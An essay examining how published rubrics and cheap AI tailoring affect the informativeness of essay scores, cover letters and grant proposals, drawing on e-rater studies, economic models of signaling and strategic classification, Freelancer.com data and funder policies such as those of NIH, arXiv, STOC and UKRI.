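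*Stumping E-Rater* (2001), by Donald Powers and colleagues, describes a study in which ETS invited writing experts to fool its essay-scoring program, e-rater. The experts received detailed information about how e-rater worked, much as an applicant does from a published rubric. They wrote essays that they hoped would score higher or lower than they deserved, and two trained readers also scored each essay for comparison. The experts were more successful at pushing scores too high than too low. One expert wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times and received the top score. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might be inaccurate if used alone to score a high-stakes test.

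Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, became the best-known critic of such programs. He argued that e-rater favored long essays, long sentences and uncommon words, and did not check whether statements were true. In 2014 he and a group of students built the Babel generator, which turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks.

ETS staff replied that they had not designed e-rater to check facts and that human readers also scored the essays on their high-stakes admissions tests. They later developed a filter to detect Babel essays. These are reasonable answers to pure nonsense, which any attentive reader would notice. They are weaker against a competent writer who pads a thin argument with long words, because that essay passes the filter and looks normal to a hurried reader.

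ETS researchers also argued that a student who can supply everything e-rater measures is writing well, not gaming the program. This is close to the school principal's defense of teaching to the test. The Babel essays are a counterexample, since they had many of the measured features but no meaning. ETS's main evidence was that e-rater agreed with human readers about as well as human readers agreed with each other. But most of the essays used in that comparison came from people who weren't trying to exploit the program. Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect less agreement when writers do try to exploit it.

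### Does sharing a rubric help students learn?

Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy*, combined 21 studies that compared students who did and did not use a rubric. On average, students with a rubric scored 0.57 standard deviations higher. The researchers lowered this estimate to 0.45 to allow for journals' preference for positive results, and to 0.33 when they assumed that preference was severe. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.56 standard deviations to a gain of 1.70.

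The benefits of rubrics were uneven in Andrade's experiment. The rubric made no measurable difference to the first essay, which was persuasive. On the second, about a journey, students with a rubric scored almost half a point higher on a four-point scale, but this comparison involved only 37 essays. The rubric again made no overall difference on the third, and girls who had it may have done slightly worse. Introducing each rubric took less than 40 minutes of class time. Students who had received rubrics could name more of the qualities of good writing afterwards, but evidently found it harder to use that knowledge in an essay.

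Jonsson and colleagues went back to 15 of the stronger studies to find out why some interventions worked and others did not. The next table gives five examples, with effects in standard deviations.

| Task | What students did with the rubric | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary school essays | Checked their own drafts against it, then revised | 0.66 to 0.99 |
| High school writing | Learned how to revise a first draft with it | 0.92 to 1.62 |
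| University online discussions | Found it posted in the forum, with no instruction | −0.18 to 0.12 |
| Elementary school science answers | Used criteria on science words, completeness and detail | −0.07 to −0.05 |
| Middle-school science writing | Used criteria that included restating the question | −0.05 |

In the successful studies, teachers usually explained what the rubric meant and how to use it, and students wrote a draft, got feedback or assessed themselves, and then revised. Students in the two science studies also had explanations and a chance to revise, but the criteria covered only the form of an answer. One task asked whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or loose crystals, and a reminder to include details does not help a student who does not know which dissolves faster.

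Students who had the rubric in front of them often scored no higher, even when markers used the same criteria, which suggests that publishing a rubric does not always inflate scores. Students can exploit a rubric only if they can produce the work it rewards.

The successes are harder to interpret. In the elementary school essay study, which Andrade led, students underlined a key phrase in the rubric, such as "clearly states an opinion", and then underlined the place in their draft where they had done it. If they could not find it, they wrote themselves a reminder to add it. This is a good way to teach revision, but a student who cared only about satisfying the rubric would do the same thing. Andrade's 2001 experiment has the same ambiguity, because her team scored the essays with nearly the same rubrics that the students had received. Panadero and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often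 use the rubric to judge whether students have improved, which may make the effect look larger. Their average effect of 0.45 is nearly three times the benefit that Becker found for SAT mathematics coaching. This could be because rubrics teach unusually well or because rubric scores are unusually easy to raise.

In *Resetting the Score*, Tackitt and Eubanks (2020) followed 1,887 University of South Florida students through two successive writing courses graded with a common rubric. Average scores rose over the three assignments of the fall course, fell at the start of the spring course, and then climbed back to about where they had been. The drop also appeared among the 892 students who kept the same instructor, and it is unlikely that students' writing had worsened over the winter break. Instructors may have graded harshly at first and then more leniently, or rewarded effort, or the spring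 assignments may have been harder. Whatever the reason, the steady rise within each course is poor evidence of how much the students had learned.

Defenders of rubrics can fairly answer that the case for harm is even weaker. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 27 publications that criticized rubrics and found that few offered direct or strong evidence. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and many assumed that teachers use rubrics only for final marks. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, the remaining criticisms largely disappear when teachers use rubrics for feedback instead.

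That is a good defense of rubrics in the classroom, where a student who misreads a criterion gets a comment and another try. It does not extend to funders or hiring panels, which use their rubrics to make final decisions. Evidence for criteria compliance is also scarce partly because of how researchers have measured success. When they measure it with the rubric, an essay that complies without being any better still counts as an improvement.

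### When writing to a rubric is learning

The difference depends on whether the change that raised the score would matter to a good reader who had never seen the rubric. Andrade's rubric for persuasive essays had a criterion for considering reasons against the writer's claim. She included it because people tend to overlook opposing arguments, mostly from not thinking to look for them. A student who follows that prompt and answers a serious objection has written an essay that such a reader would also find more persuasive. But only a scorer looking for a lesson would give credit for the one tacked on to the end of the journey essay.

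To meet the same criterion, a student can answer the strongest objection to her view or invent a weak one and dismiss it in a sentence, and a scorer in a hurry may give both the same mark. Preteaching in Vermont was similar. A student who learned from the pencils how to summarize a set of numbers could use that skill on the raisins and many other problems, while one who memorized the steps could do little more than repeat them.

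It also matters whether the score is meant to describe the work or the person who made it. If a student answers an objection because the rubric reminded her to, her essay is better, but she may not do it again without the reminder. The judges of an essay prize can welcome the improvement because they want a good essay, but a university that uses the essay to choose students has learned less about her than it thinks if she would never have considered the objection on her own.

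## What changes when tailoring a submission costs almost nothing?

Tailoring means shaping a submission to the known criteria, whether or not this improves the work. A grant applicant who wanted to do it thoroughly used to give up a weekend or hire a consultant. Now she can paste the rubric and her draft into a chatbot and get back a version that addresses every criterion within minutes. To see how this affects scores, it helps to split a score into three parts:

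score = quality + tailoring + error

Quality is what the evaluator wants to measure. Tailoring is the points gained by shaping the submission, beyond any real improvement, and error covers accidents such as a tired reviewer. When tailoring takes almost no effort, its effect on a competition depends on who gains from it, how much higher the scale allows their scores to go, and whether tailoring used to reveal anything about the applicant.

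### When everyone gains the same amount

Suppose scores average 60 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and a funder supports every proposal that scores above 70. If scores follow a normal curve, 16% pass. Then all the applicants start using AI and each gains 8 points. Now 42% pass, though no proposal is any better. A funder that takes the top-scoring 16% would still choose the same proposals, because an equal gain doesn't change the ranking. The first funder could raise its pass mark to 78 if it knew the size of the gain, but it can't work that out from the scores alone.

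Another weakness of pass marks is that applicants need to tailor a submission only enough to cross the line. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. A Contestant sees the rule and can spend resources to change what the Jury observes, but does so only if acceptance is worth more than the resources it takes. In the paper's example, a school bases admissions on the number of books in a child's home because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

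The school can still select the families it wants as long as books cost something. Suppose a book costs $10, a place is worth just over $1,000 to every family, and the school wants children whose homes already had at least 50 books. Every family will buy up to 100 more to get in, so the school can set its mark at 150 and admit exactly the families it wanted. This is wasteful, since a family that started with 50 books must buy 100 useless ones. For a broad class of costs, Hardt and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find rules that come close to the best possible. But if books are free, every family can reach any mark the school sets.

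### When some people gain more than others

Rankings suffer when gains are unequal. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give each person a "natural action", which for an applicant is the score she would get if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability, which may reflect skill, money or willingness. Their model can be written as:

score = natural score + m × β × gaming ability

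Here m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is how strongly the decision depends on the score. If everyone has the same gaming ability, an applicant's natural score can still be inferred perfectly from the observed one, but when that ability varies, a high score may belong to a strong applicant or to one who is good at gaming.

In Frankel and Kartik's worked example, natural scores and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, and m is 1. If the evaluator takes scores at face value (β = 1), half of the variation in scores comes from gaming. An evaluator who notices this will give scores less weight, which gives applicants less reason to game them. β settles at about 0.68, and natural scores then account for 68% of the variation. The paper's main result is that the evaluator should commit to an even lower weight, in this case about 0.59. Applicants then game less, and natural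 scores account for 74% of the variation. The evaluator has to keep to 0.59 even though the scores would now justify a weight of 0.74, because applicants who expected the higher weight would game more.

AI could make the ranking in this model more or less informative. It makes scores easier to manipulate, which raises m, but it may also make people more equal in gaming ability. The ranking's informativeness depends on m multiplied by the spread in gaming ability, relative to the spread in natural scores. If m doubles while the spread in gaming ability halves, the ranking is as informative as before. The ranking gets worse if, for example, a funder forbids AI but cannot detect it. Applicants who obey then fall behind those who do not, and the score partly measures willingness to break the rule. Frankel and Kartik (2019) use a more general model in *Muddled Information* and find that higher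 stakes or easier manipulation make people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what they would have done anyway.

How the score is used also matters. According to *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026), purifying a metric can backfire when evaluations set prices, but never when they allot a fixed number of places by rank, because in that case it always reduces average gaming.

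### When scores crowd near the top

Every rubric has a maximum score, so an applicant who already has 38 of the 40 points for method can gain only two more, while one who has 25 can gain 15. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) also cites evidence that AI helps less able writers most. Both effects bring scores closer together, and small chance differences in scoring then decide who wins.

Testing specialists measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people:

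reliability = quality variance ÷ (quality variance + error variance)

If the quality variance visible in scores is 1.0 and the error variance is 0.25, reliability is 1.0 ÷ 1.25, or 0.80. If tailoring then shrinks every visible difference in quality to 30% of its former size, the visible quality variance falls to 0.09, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. The error variance stays the same, so reliability drops to 0.09 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.26. The last two rows of the table assume that quality and error are both normally distributed.

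| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quality variance visible in scores | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Error variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Chance that the better of two applicants, one standard deviation apart in quality, scores higher | 92% | 66% |
| Average quality of the top-scoring 10%, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.57 | 0.90 |

The winners are still better than average, but the competition has lost much of its benefit. More reviewers would help, because their errors partly cancel out. But to get back to 0.80, the funder would need to cut the error variance to 0.0225, which takes about 11 times as many independent reviews, or a panel of 33 instead of three.

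The fall to 0.09 is an assumption, and real crowding may be milder. The 2026 study *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* found some crowding when AI systems scored candidates on AI-written cover letters alone. Scores rose markedly, and the gap between high-fit and moderate-fit candidates narrowed. The evaluators still agreed strongly about which candidates were better. This is somewhat reassuring about random error, although AI evaluators could also agree because they share preferences.

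### When tailoring used to be easier for good applicants

The effort behind a submission can itself be informative, though so far we have treated tailoring only as an obstacle to measuring quality. Spence (1973) explains how effort can be informative in *Job Market Signaling*. He imagines two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. Education does not affect productivity in this example, but y units of it cost the more productive workers y/2 and the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

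A less productive worker will not get the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be above 1. A more productive worker will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly. Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs able people less. Without that difference, everyone faces the same tradeoff and makes the same choice.

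Someone who understood the job might write a carefully tailored cover letter in an hour, while an unsuitable applicant would need a whole evening and would often decide it was not worth the trouble.

Low cost alone does not destroy such a signal. If AI cut the cost of education to a tenth for both of Spence's groups, the employer could still separate them by requiring between 10 and 20 units. But an evaluator with a 100-point rubric cannot raise the requirement above 100 points. And if AI makes the cost the same for both groups, no requirement can separate them. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulated an online labor market in which written applications carried no information about ability. In that simulation, employers hired the top fifth of workers 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often than before AI.

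In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models a case between these extremes, where AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones but does not make them equal. A slightly better application no longer shows that an applicant is strong, because a weak applicant with AI can produce it with less effort than a strong applicant working by hand. Strong applicants may have to produce something far more elaborate to stand out, or they may give up and submit the same thing as everyone else. If they do stand out, the evaluator learns as much as before, but the extra work can exceed the effort AI saves.

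Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, similarly find that when weaker early-career workers buy AI output, stronger ones must show more and may work harder than they did before AI. If AI is abundant and workers can also sell output, what they show no longer depends on their effort. Vaccari's strong applicants can also prove themselves with evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial, though employers can run only a limited number of these trials.

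### Can better weights reward the real work?

The economics of incentives gives some reason to doubt that changing how many points each criterion carries would fix the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Their leading example is paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and students' speaking and writing. Because rewarding one task draws effort away from the others, the reward for any one task should be weaker when the others are harder to measure, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

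When tailoring a proposal takes little effort, a researcher no longer has to take 20 hours from her experiments to polish it. But she also has less reason to spend those hours on the experiments if a polished proposal based on weaker experiments would score almost as well.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) determine precisely whether any set of weights can restore that reason. In their model, unlike Hardt and colleagues', the evaluator may want some of the effort people make to raise their scores. For example, a student has a fixed amount of time, and her grade depends on a test and homework. Studying improves both scores, cheating improves only the test score, and copying answers improves only the homework score.

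Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to each of a student's two scores, while an hour of cheating adds three points to her test score alone and an hour of copying adds three points to the other score alone. If only the test counted, she would cheat. But matching an hour of studying on both scores would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. If the teacher weights the scores equally, studying is the better use of her time.

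Now let AI raise each shortcut to five points an hour. She can match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, and she has 12 minutes left over to raise her grade further. No weighting can make studying worthwhile. The general condition for this example is:

(studying's effect on the test ÷ cheating's) + (studying's effect on homework ÷ copying's) ≥ 1

The sum is 4/3 when shortcuts are worth three points and 0.8 when they are worth five, and it approaches zero as shortcuts become effortless. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if some rule that never penalizes a higher mark can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. So a more elaborate formula will not fix a rubric on which every line has an easy shortcut. The teacher needs a measure that shortcuts cannot raise, such as a supervised exam on which only studying improves the score. If she adds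 one and gives it enough weight, the student will study again.

These results assume that the student knows exactly how her effort turns into marks. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the question to people who do not fully understand the rule, and to pass-or-fail decisions, where people stop working once they are likely enough to pass.

### Coaching a student and optimizing a document

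Much of the research on school testing also applies to AI-tailored submissions because a rubric, like a test, covers only part of what it is meant to assess. One difference is that a student may learn something from being coached for a test, while AI tailoring changes the submission rather than the person submitting it.

Brazil's national exam, the ENEM, originally measured the quality of high schools. Federal universities adopted it for admissions at different times from 2009 to 2017, so similar students took the same exam with different stakes depending on their state and year. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) found that higher stakes widened the score gap between private and public school students by about 10%. The gains were especially large at private schools with a curriculum built around test preparation. Yet scores also became better predictors of who would stay in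 college and graduate, with correlations 10 to 30% higher. This held among students in the same college programs, so high scorers' admission to better programs does not fully explain it.

One would expect the opposite if preparation were pure gaming. The private school students improved across a broad range of skills, especially those that predicted success in college. Preparing for the exam may also have revealed diligence or an ability to learn. The evidence on earnings was inconclusive because the students were too early in their careers.

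An applicant can use a chatbot to write an excellent answer to "What are the main risks to your project?" without thinking about the risks herself. She may learn something if she reads the answer and revises her plan, but the process doesn't require her to. A university can also infer something about a student's persistence from months of exam preparation, but a funder learns almost nothing about an applicant from her pasting a rubric into a chatbot.

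The other large difference is speed. Teachers need time to learn a test and adjust their lessons, and even in Kentucky the gap between state and national scores took two years to appear. Applicants can tailor a submission to a new rubric the day the funder publishes it. When an online labor platform introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52%, a decline that *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) describes as immediate. An evaluator who waits for several years of scores before checking for inflation may already have chosen several rounds of winners badly.

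### Does cheap help make competitions fairer?

Before AI, some applicants had consultants, experienced colleagues or a university office to polish their proposals, while others wrote alone in their second language. If AI gives everyone the help that only some had, it removes an unfair advantage and may make scores more accurate.

The score model supports this. Suppose quality contributes 1.0 to the variance in scores, error contributes 0.25, and unequal access to help, which is unrelated to quality, contributes 0.5. Quality then accounts for 57% of the variance. If a free tool gives everyone the same help, the 0.5 disappears and quality's share rises to 80%. Vaccari cites a study by Wiles and colleagues in which writing software that did not generate text increased hiring, with no evidence that employers were less satisfied. We would expect this result if employers had been overlooking good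 workers because of clumsy writing.

Spence's example also shows that signaling can waste effort. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the employer requires 1.5 units of education. After subtracting the cost of that education, the better workers are left with 1.25, and the others get 1. If nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and both groups would be better off. Applicants who spend their weekends tailoring proposals might likewise be glad if tailoring lost its value.

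This argument is strong where the old advantage came from money or native English and the evaluator ranks applicants on a scale with room above the best scores. It doesn't apply to a fixed pass mark, and it fails if everyone's scores end up close together. Applicants may also get unequal help, since the best tools may cost more. In Vaccari's model, an AI provider can profit from improving its tool for weaker applicants, because stronger ones must then buy more assistance to stay ahead.

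In the Brazilian results, the preparation that favored wealthier students also made scores more informative. This suggests that removing a paid advantage can leave an evaluator with less information if people were paying for real learning. A consultant's wording, by contrast, gave a funder little information about the research. Evaluators are likely to lose the most information where applicants had to write for themselves and writing well required understanding the work, as in the cover letter that a suitable candidate could finish in an hour.

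## What have AI-written applications done to competitions with published criteria?

People blame AI for three problems in competitions: more submissions, more similar submissions, and scores that predict less about who will do good work. Each can occur without the others. A funder might receive twice as many proposals and still rank them well if it can find enough reviewers. Or its scores might become less predictive even though proposals are no more numerous or alike than before. The problems also need different remedies, since limiting applications does not help a panel tell strong proposals from weak ones.

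The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, an online labor market where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a brief cover letter. Employers there do not publish a rubric, but a job post serves much the same purpose, because workers can learn from it what the employer wants and tailor their letters to it.

### How researchers measured tailoring

*Making Talk Cheap* covers about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. The researchers had a language model mark application letters against nine criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2. Five criteria concern the particular job, such as whether the worker has read the details and understands how complex the task is, and these count double. The other four cover general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The final scale runs from 0 to 18. A worker who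 had sent nearly the same letter elsewhere got zero on the job-specific criteria. In a small check, the model agreed with a human reader at least as closely as two human readers agreed with each other.

Cui and colleagues used a simpler measure on 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site, from January to September 2023. They calculated how many words a letter shares with the job post, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. If a client wants a horizontal scrolling section on a WordPress site, a worker who mentions horizontal scrolling scores higher than one who promises good work on time. The measure is crude because anyone can copy such terms without understanding them. Still, before AI, a worker whose letter was one standard deviation more tailored by this measure was 17% more likely to get the job.

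In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote a cover letter based on the job post and the worker's profile. Employers could not see who had used it. By comparing workers with and without the button, Cui and colleagues estimate that using it increased how closely letters were tailored to the job post by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button.

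The next table gives the main results from *Making Talk Cheap*. The later figures for tailoring and prices come from jobs posted after March 26, 2024, when the AI button had been available for almost a year.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer considered (estimate) | 12 | 17 |
| Average tailoring score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of tailoring scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
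| Price cut that helps as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut that helps as much as one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

### More submissions

After ChatGPT's release, applications per coding job more than doubled, while employers filled about the same share of jobs, so an application's chance of winning fell by more than half. The share of applications that employers considered also fell, from about 40% to about 25%.

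AI may not have caused all of this increase, because the comparison spans more than three years and the site was also attracting more people. About 92,000 workers applied for these jobs in the earlier period and 134,000 in the later one. Cui and colleagues found no large rise in applications in the five months after the AI button appeared. They suggest the site's limits may explain this, since a free member could send only 6 applications a month and a member with the button could typically send 100. But those limits applied to each worker, so they could not stop new workers from joining.

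Academic computer science has seen a similar jump. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions, even though the conference had limited each author to five.

Research funders also report more applications than they can comfortably handle. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, describes very high volumes and low success rates in some of its competitions. In *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) attributes the pressure partly to AI and partly to tighter finances, which leave researchers with fewer competitions to enter and more need to win them. Tighter finances would increase applications even without AI. The rise in submissions is easy to document, but none of these figures shows how much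 of the rise AI caused.

### More similar submissions

AI made cover letters more alike in one respect. Cui and colleagues found that workers who had previously written generic letters gained most from the button. A worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained only about half as much as the average worker.

Yet the spread of tailoring scores in *Making Talk Cheap* grew by more than half, probably because only some workers used AI. Letters written with the site's AI button averaged 11.9 points, compared with 7.5 for all letters in the same period. AI can narrow the gap between strong and weak writers who use it while opening a new one between users and non-users. As of mid-2024, scores had not clustered near the maximum of 18. The results are closer to unequal gains among applicants than to everyone ending up near the top.

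Both studies compare letters with job posts rather than with one another, so a wide spread of scores does not prove that the letters were varied. Two letters that both score 12 may be nearly identical or have almost nothing in common.

Research grants provide better evidence of convergence. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied two American agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which both publish their review criteria. Two large research universities supplied every proposal they had sent to either agency with a start date from 2021 to 2025, including unsuccessful ones. The researchers also collected the public summaries of all the agencies' awards from the same period.

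The study estimated AI use by having a language model rewrite summaries from 2021, before ChatGPT, and comparing how often particular words appeared in the two versions. It used the differences to estimate what fraction of the sentences in a later summary AI had changed. The estimates were stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. They fell into two clusters, one near zero and the other around 10 to 15% of sentences, so some researchers apparently avoided AI while others used it substantially.

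Qian and colleagues measured how much each summary's content differed from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year. They used software that turns a scientific text into a list of numbers, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. They then ranked the summaries within each agency and year from most ordinary to most distinctive. At the NSF, awards at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked about 5 percentile points lower in distinctiveness than awards at the 25th percentile. At the NIH, the difference was about 4 points. The pattern also held among the universities' submissions, which included unfunded proposals.

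These comparisons are between different proposals by the same investigator, so the results can't be explained by conventional researchers being more likely to use AI alone. But a researcher might use AI for a routine follow-up project and write her unusual proposal without it. AI use would then be correlated with conventional ideas without causing them, so Qian and colleagues call their results associations.

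To test whether AI only makes the prose more uniform, the researchers had a language model rewrite the 2021 summaries and measured their distinctiveness again. It barely changed, although the wording was very different, which suggests that the later shift involved what the proposals were about. The planned research may not have changed, however, because a researcher can describe the same experiments in terms of whatever the agency has lately funded. Unlike an instruction to polish a summary, an instruction to make it fit the agency's priorities might change its emphasis.

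The shift is modest, and it brings proposals closer to past awards, not necessarily to one another. But if many proposals move toward the same center, they will usually end up closer together too. This matters to a funder that wants to support a wide range of ideas, even if each proposal is good.

### Scores that predict less

The clearest damage in the cover-letter studies was that a tailored letter revealed less about the worker. *Making Talk Cheap* found that before ChatGPT, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7 percentage point increase in the chance that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, the estimate was almost exactly zero. The later period had fewer hires, 1,659 against 8,185, but enough to rule out an effect a third as large per point.

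Researchers can observe ratings only for hired workers, which may hide part of the link between letter quality and ratings. An employer who hires someone with a poor letter has probably seen another strength, and that worker may do well because of it. But this should have been a bigger problem before ChatGPT, when employers relied more on letters, so it cannot easily explain why the link disappeared later.

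The letters had been useful to employers because they revealed effort. Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the post and writing their reply. Those who took longer wrote more tailored letters and were more likely to finish the job well. After AI arrived, workers who spent more time on an application still did better work, and the link was nearly as strong, but employers could no longer identify these workers from their letters. Among letters written with the AI button, those that took longer scored lower for tailoring.

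Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent more time editing the AI's draft were more likely to get the job. An extra 3.2 minutes of editing was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, from an average of 0.44%. The editing itself may not have helped, since these workers may have been more interested in the job or better suited to it. Still, workers who spent extra time had a better chance of being chosen even though their tailoring scores tended to be lower.

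The link between tailoring and callbacks, the private conversations that an employer starts with an applicant, fell by the 52% already mentioned, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while newcomers to hiring cut it by a little over a quarter. The advantage of a tailored letter shrank at every level of tailoring, so the decline was not simply due to many equally good letters at the top.

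Workers who wrote without the button were also hurt. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the button. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead. But a thoughtful letter that took ten minutes to write would still have helped a worker less than before, because the employer could not tell it from one produced in seconds.

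These letters were about 90 words long, and a signal that depends on 90 seconds of effort is unusually easy to destroy. A research proposal takes weeks to write and contains technical claims that an expert can check, so the size of the effect may be different for grants.

Qian and colleagues found that NIH grant proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than the same investigators' proposals with low use. If one proposal in five normally wins, that makes the success rate a fifth higher. The researchers found no such link at the NSF.

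The NIH result could mean that AI helped researchers explain good projects, or that it helped them tailor ordinary ones. Later publications offer weak evidence that reviewers were not choosing worse projects. NIH grants with high AI use led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two, though not to more highly cited ones. But researchers who write proposals with AI probably write papers with it too, so the extra papers may reflect help with writing rather than the quality of the projects. Showing that review scores now predict results less well would require both scores and eventual results from before and after AI, and Qian and colleagues had only the decisions, not the scores.

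Universities have tested AI-written essays more directly, because researchers can submit work that they know a student did not write. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the University of Reading in which researchers submitted GPT-4's answers to unsupervised exams in five psychology modules, under the names of invented students. Markers who did not know about the experiment failed to flag 94% of the submissions. On average, the AI answers earned marks half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. The markers may have judged the quality of the answers correctly, but the marks were supposed to describe what a student knew, and no student had written these answers.

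### Who loses when written applications stop counting?

When employers stopped trusting letters, they relied more on workers' reputations. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews on the site, grew by 22%. The table above also shows that a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation was worth a price cut of about $28 before ChatGPT and $46 afterwards.

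This puts people without a record at a disadvantage. Workers who had never been hired on the site sent 12.5% of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% afterwards, so more newcomers were competing just as employers came to rely on past work. The site also lists applicants largely by reputation, so an employer who reads only the first 17 of 63 letters will miss many newcomers.

It is less certain that employers ended up with worse workers. The large losses for able workers described earlier are simulated, and Cui and colleagues saw no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed after the AI button appeared. These findings are compatible, because the same number of jobs can get done at the same price while some of the work moves from able newcomers to established workers. Five months is also a short time, and Freelancer.com is a favorable case because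 employers can easily check past reviews. A university choosing among school leavers has much less evidence beyond their applications.

In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, an essay for a British research news service, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) argue that grant panels may also respond to uninformative prose by relying more on preliminary data, established partners and past delivery. These help predict whether a project will succeed, but researchers usually need earlier funding to acquire them. Their example is a proposal to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers. It has no dataset or news partner, while a rival proposal about a widely used English system has both. A panel that always prefers the project ready to start will leave the smaller language unstudied for the same reason it was unstudied before.

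Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study of Dutch research funding by Thijs Bol and colleagues, which compared early-career applicants just above and just below the funding line. Their review scores were nearly identical, but over the next eight years the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding. Part of the gap arose because losers applied less often, and the study did not find that better research by the winners explained it. The winners' advantage predates chatbots, but AI gives panels a new reason to rely on applicants' track records. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants to help researchers with good questions but no record become competitive.

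### Limits on submissions, interviews and videos

Several institutions have responded by limiting how much each person can submit. According to Qian and colleagues, the NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as an applicant's original work. The same notice limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a preprint server where scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv described the limit as a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Submissions still rose from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October. Such a limit can stop a few people from flooding a system, but it has little effect when most of the growth comes from people who submit one or two papers each.

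The STOC 2027 program committee went further because, as it explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Besides limiting each author to five submissions, the committee makes submissions public with their authors' names and requires a video for each in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The video restores the difference in effort that signaling depends on in Spence's model, because a proof is easier to explain if one understands it. However, an author could still read out a script written by AI, and viewers cannot ask follow-up questions.

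UKRI announced eight measures, which it began to bring together in October 2026. It also wants to at least halve the time it takes to process grants by 2031, so not all of the measures are responses to AI. The table's second column gives the problem each measure seems best suited to address.

| Measure | Problem it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Limiting applications to some competitions, in partnership with research organizations | More submissions |
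| Larger and longer grants for government priorities | More submissions |
| More distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals | Shortage of reviewers |
| Testing a first sift by UKRI staff, who could reject some applications | Shortage of reviewers |
| Exploring AI-assisted assessment | Shortage of reviewers |
| In-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards | Scores that predict less |
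| Trying weighted criteria that balance excellence against a competition's aims | Poor fit with the funder's aims |
| Letting program directors choose how to assess applications | Depends on their choice |

Most of these measures reduce the number of applications or the work of judging them. Interviews are the main exception. An applicant who pasted in a chatbot's list of risks without thinking about what could go wrong with her experiment may struggle to answer questions about it on the spot. Interviews take time, so it is understandable that UKRI plans them only for higher-risk awards. Interviewers also may not judge the answers consistently.

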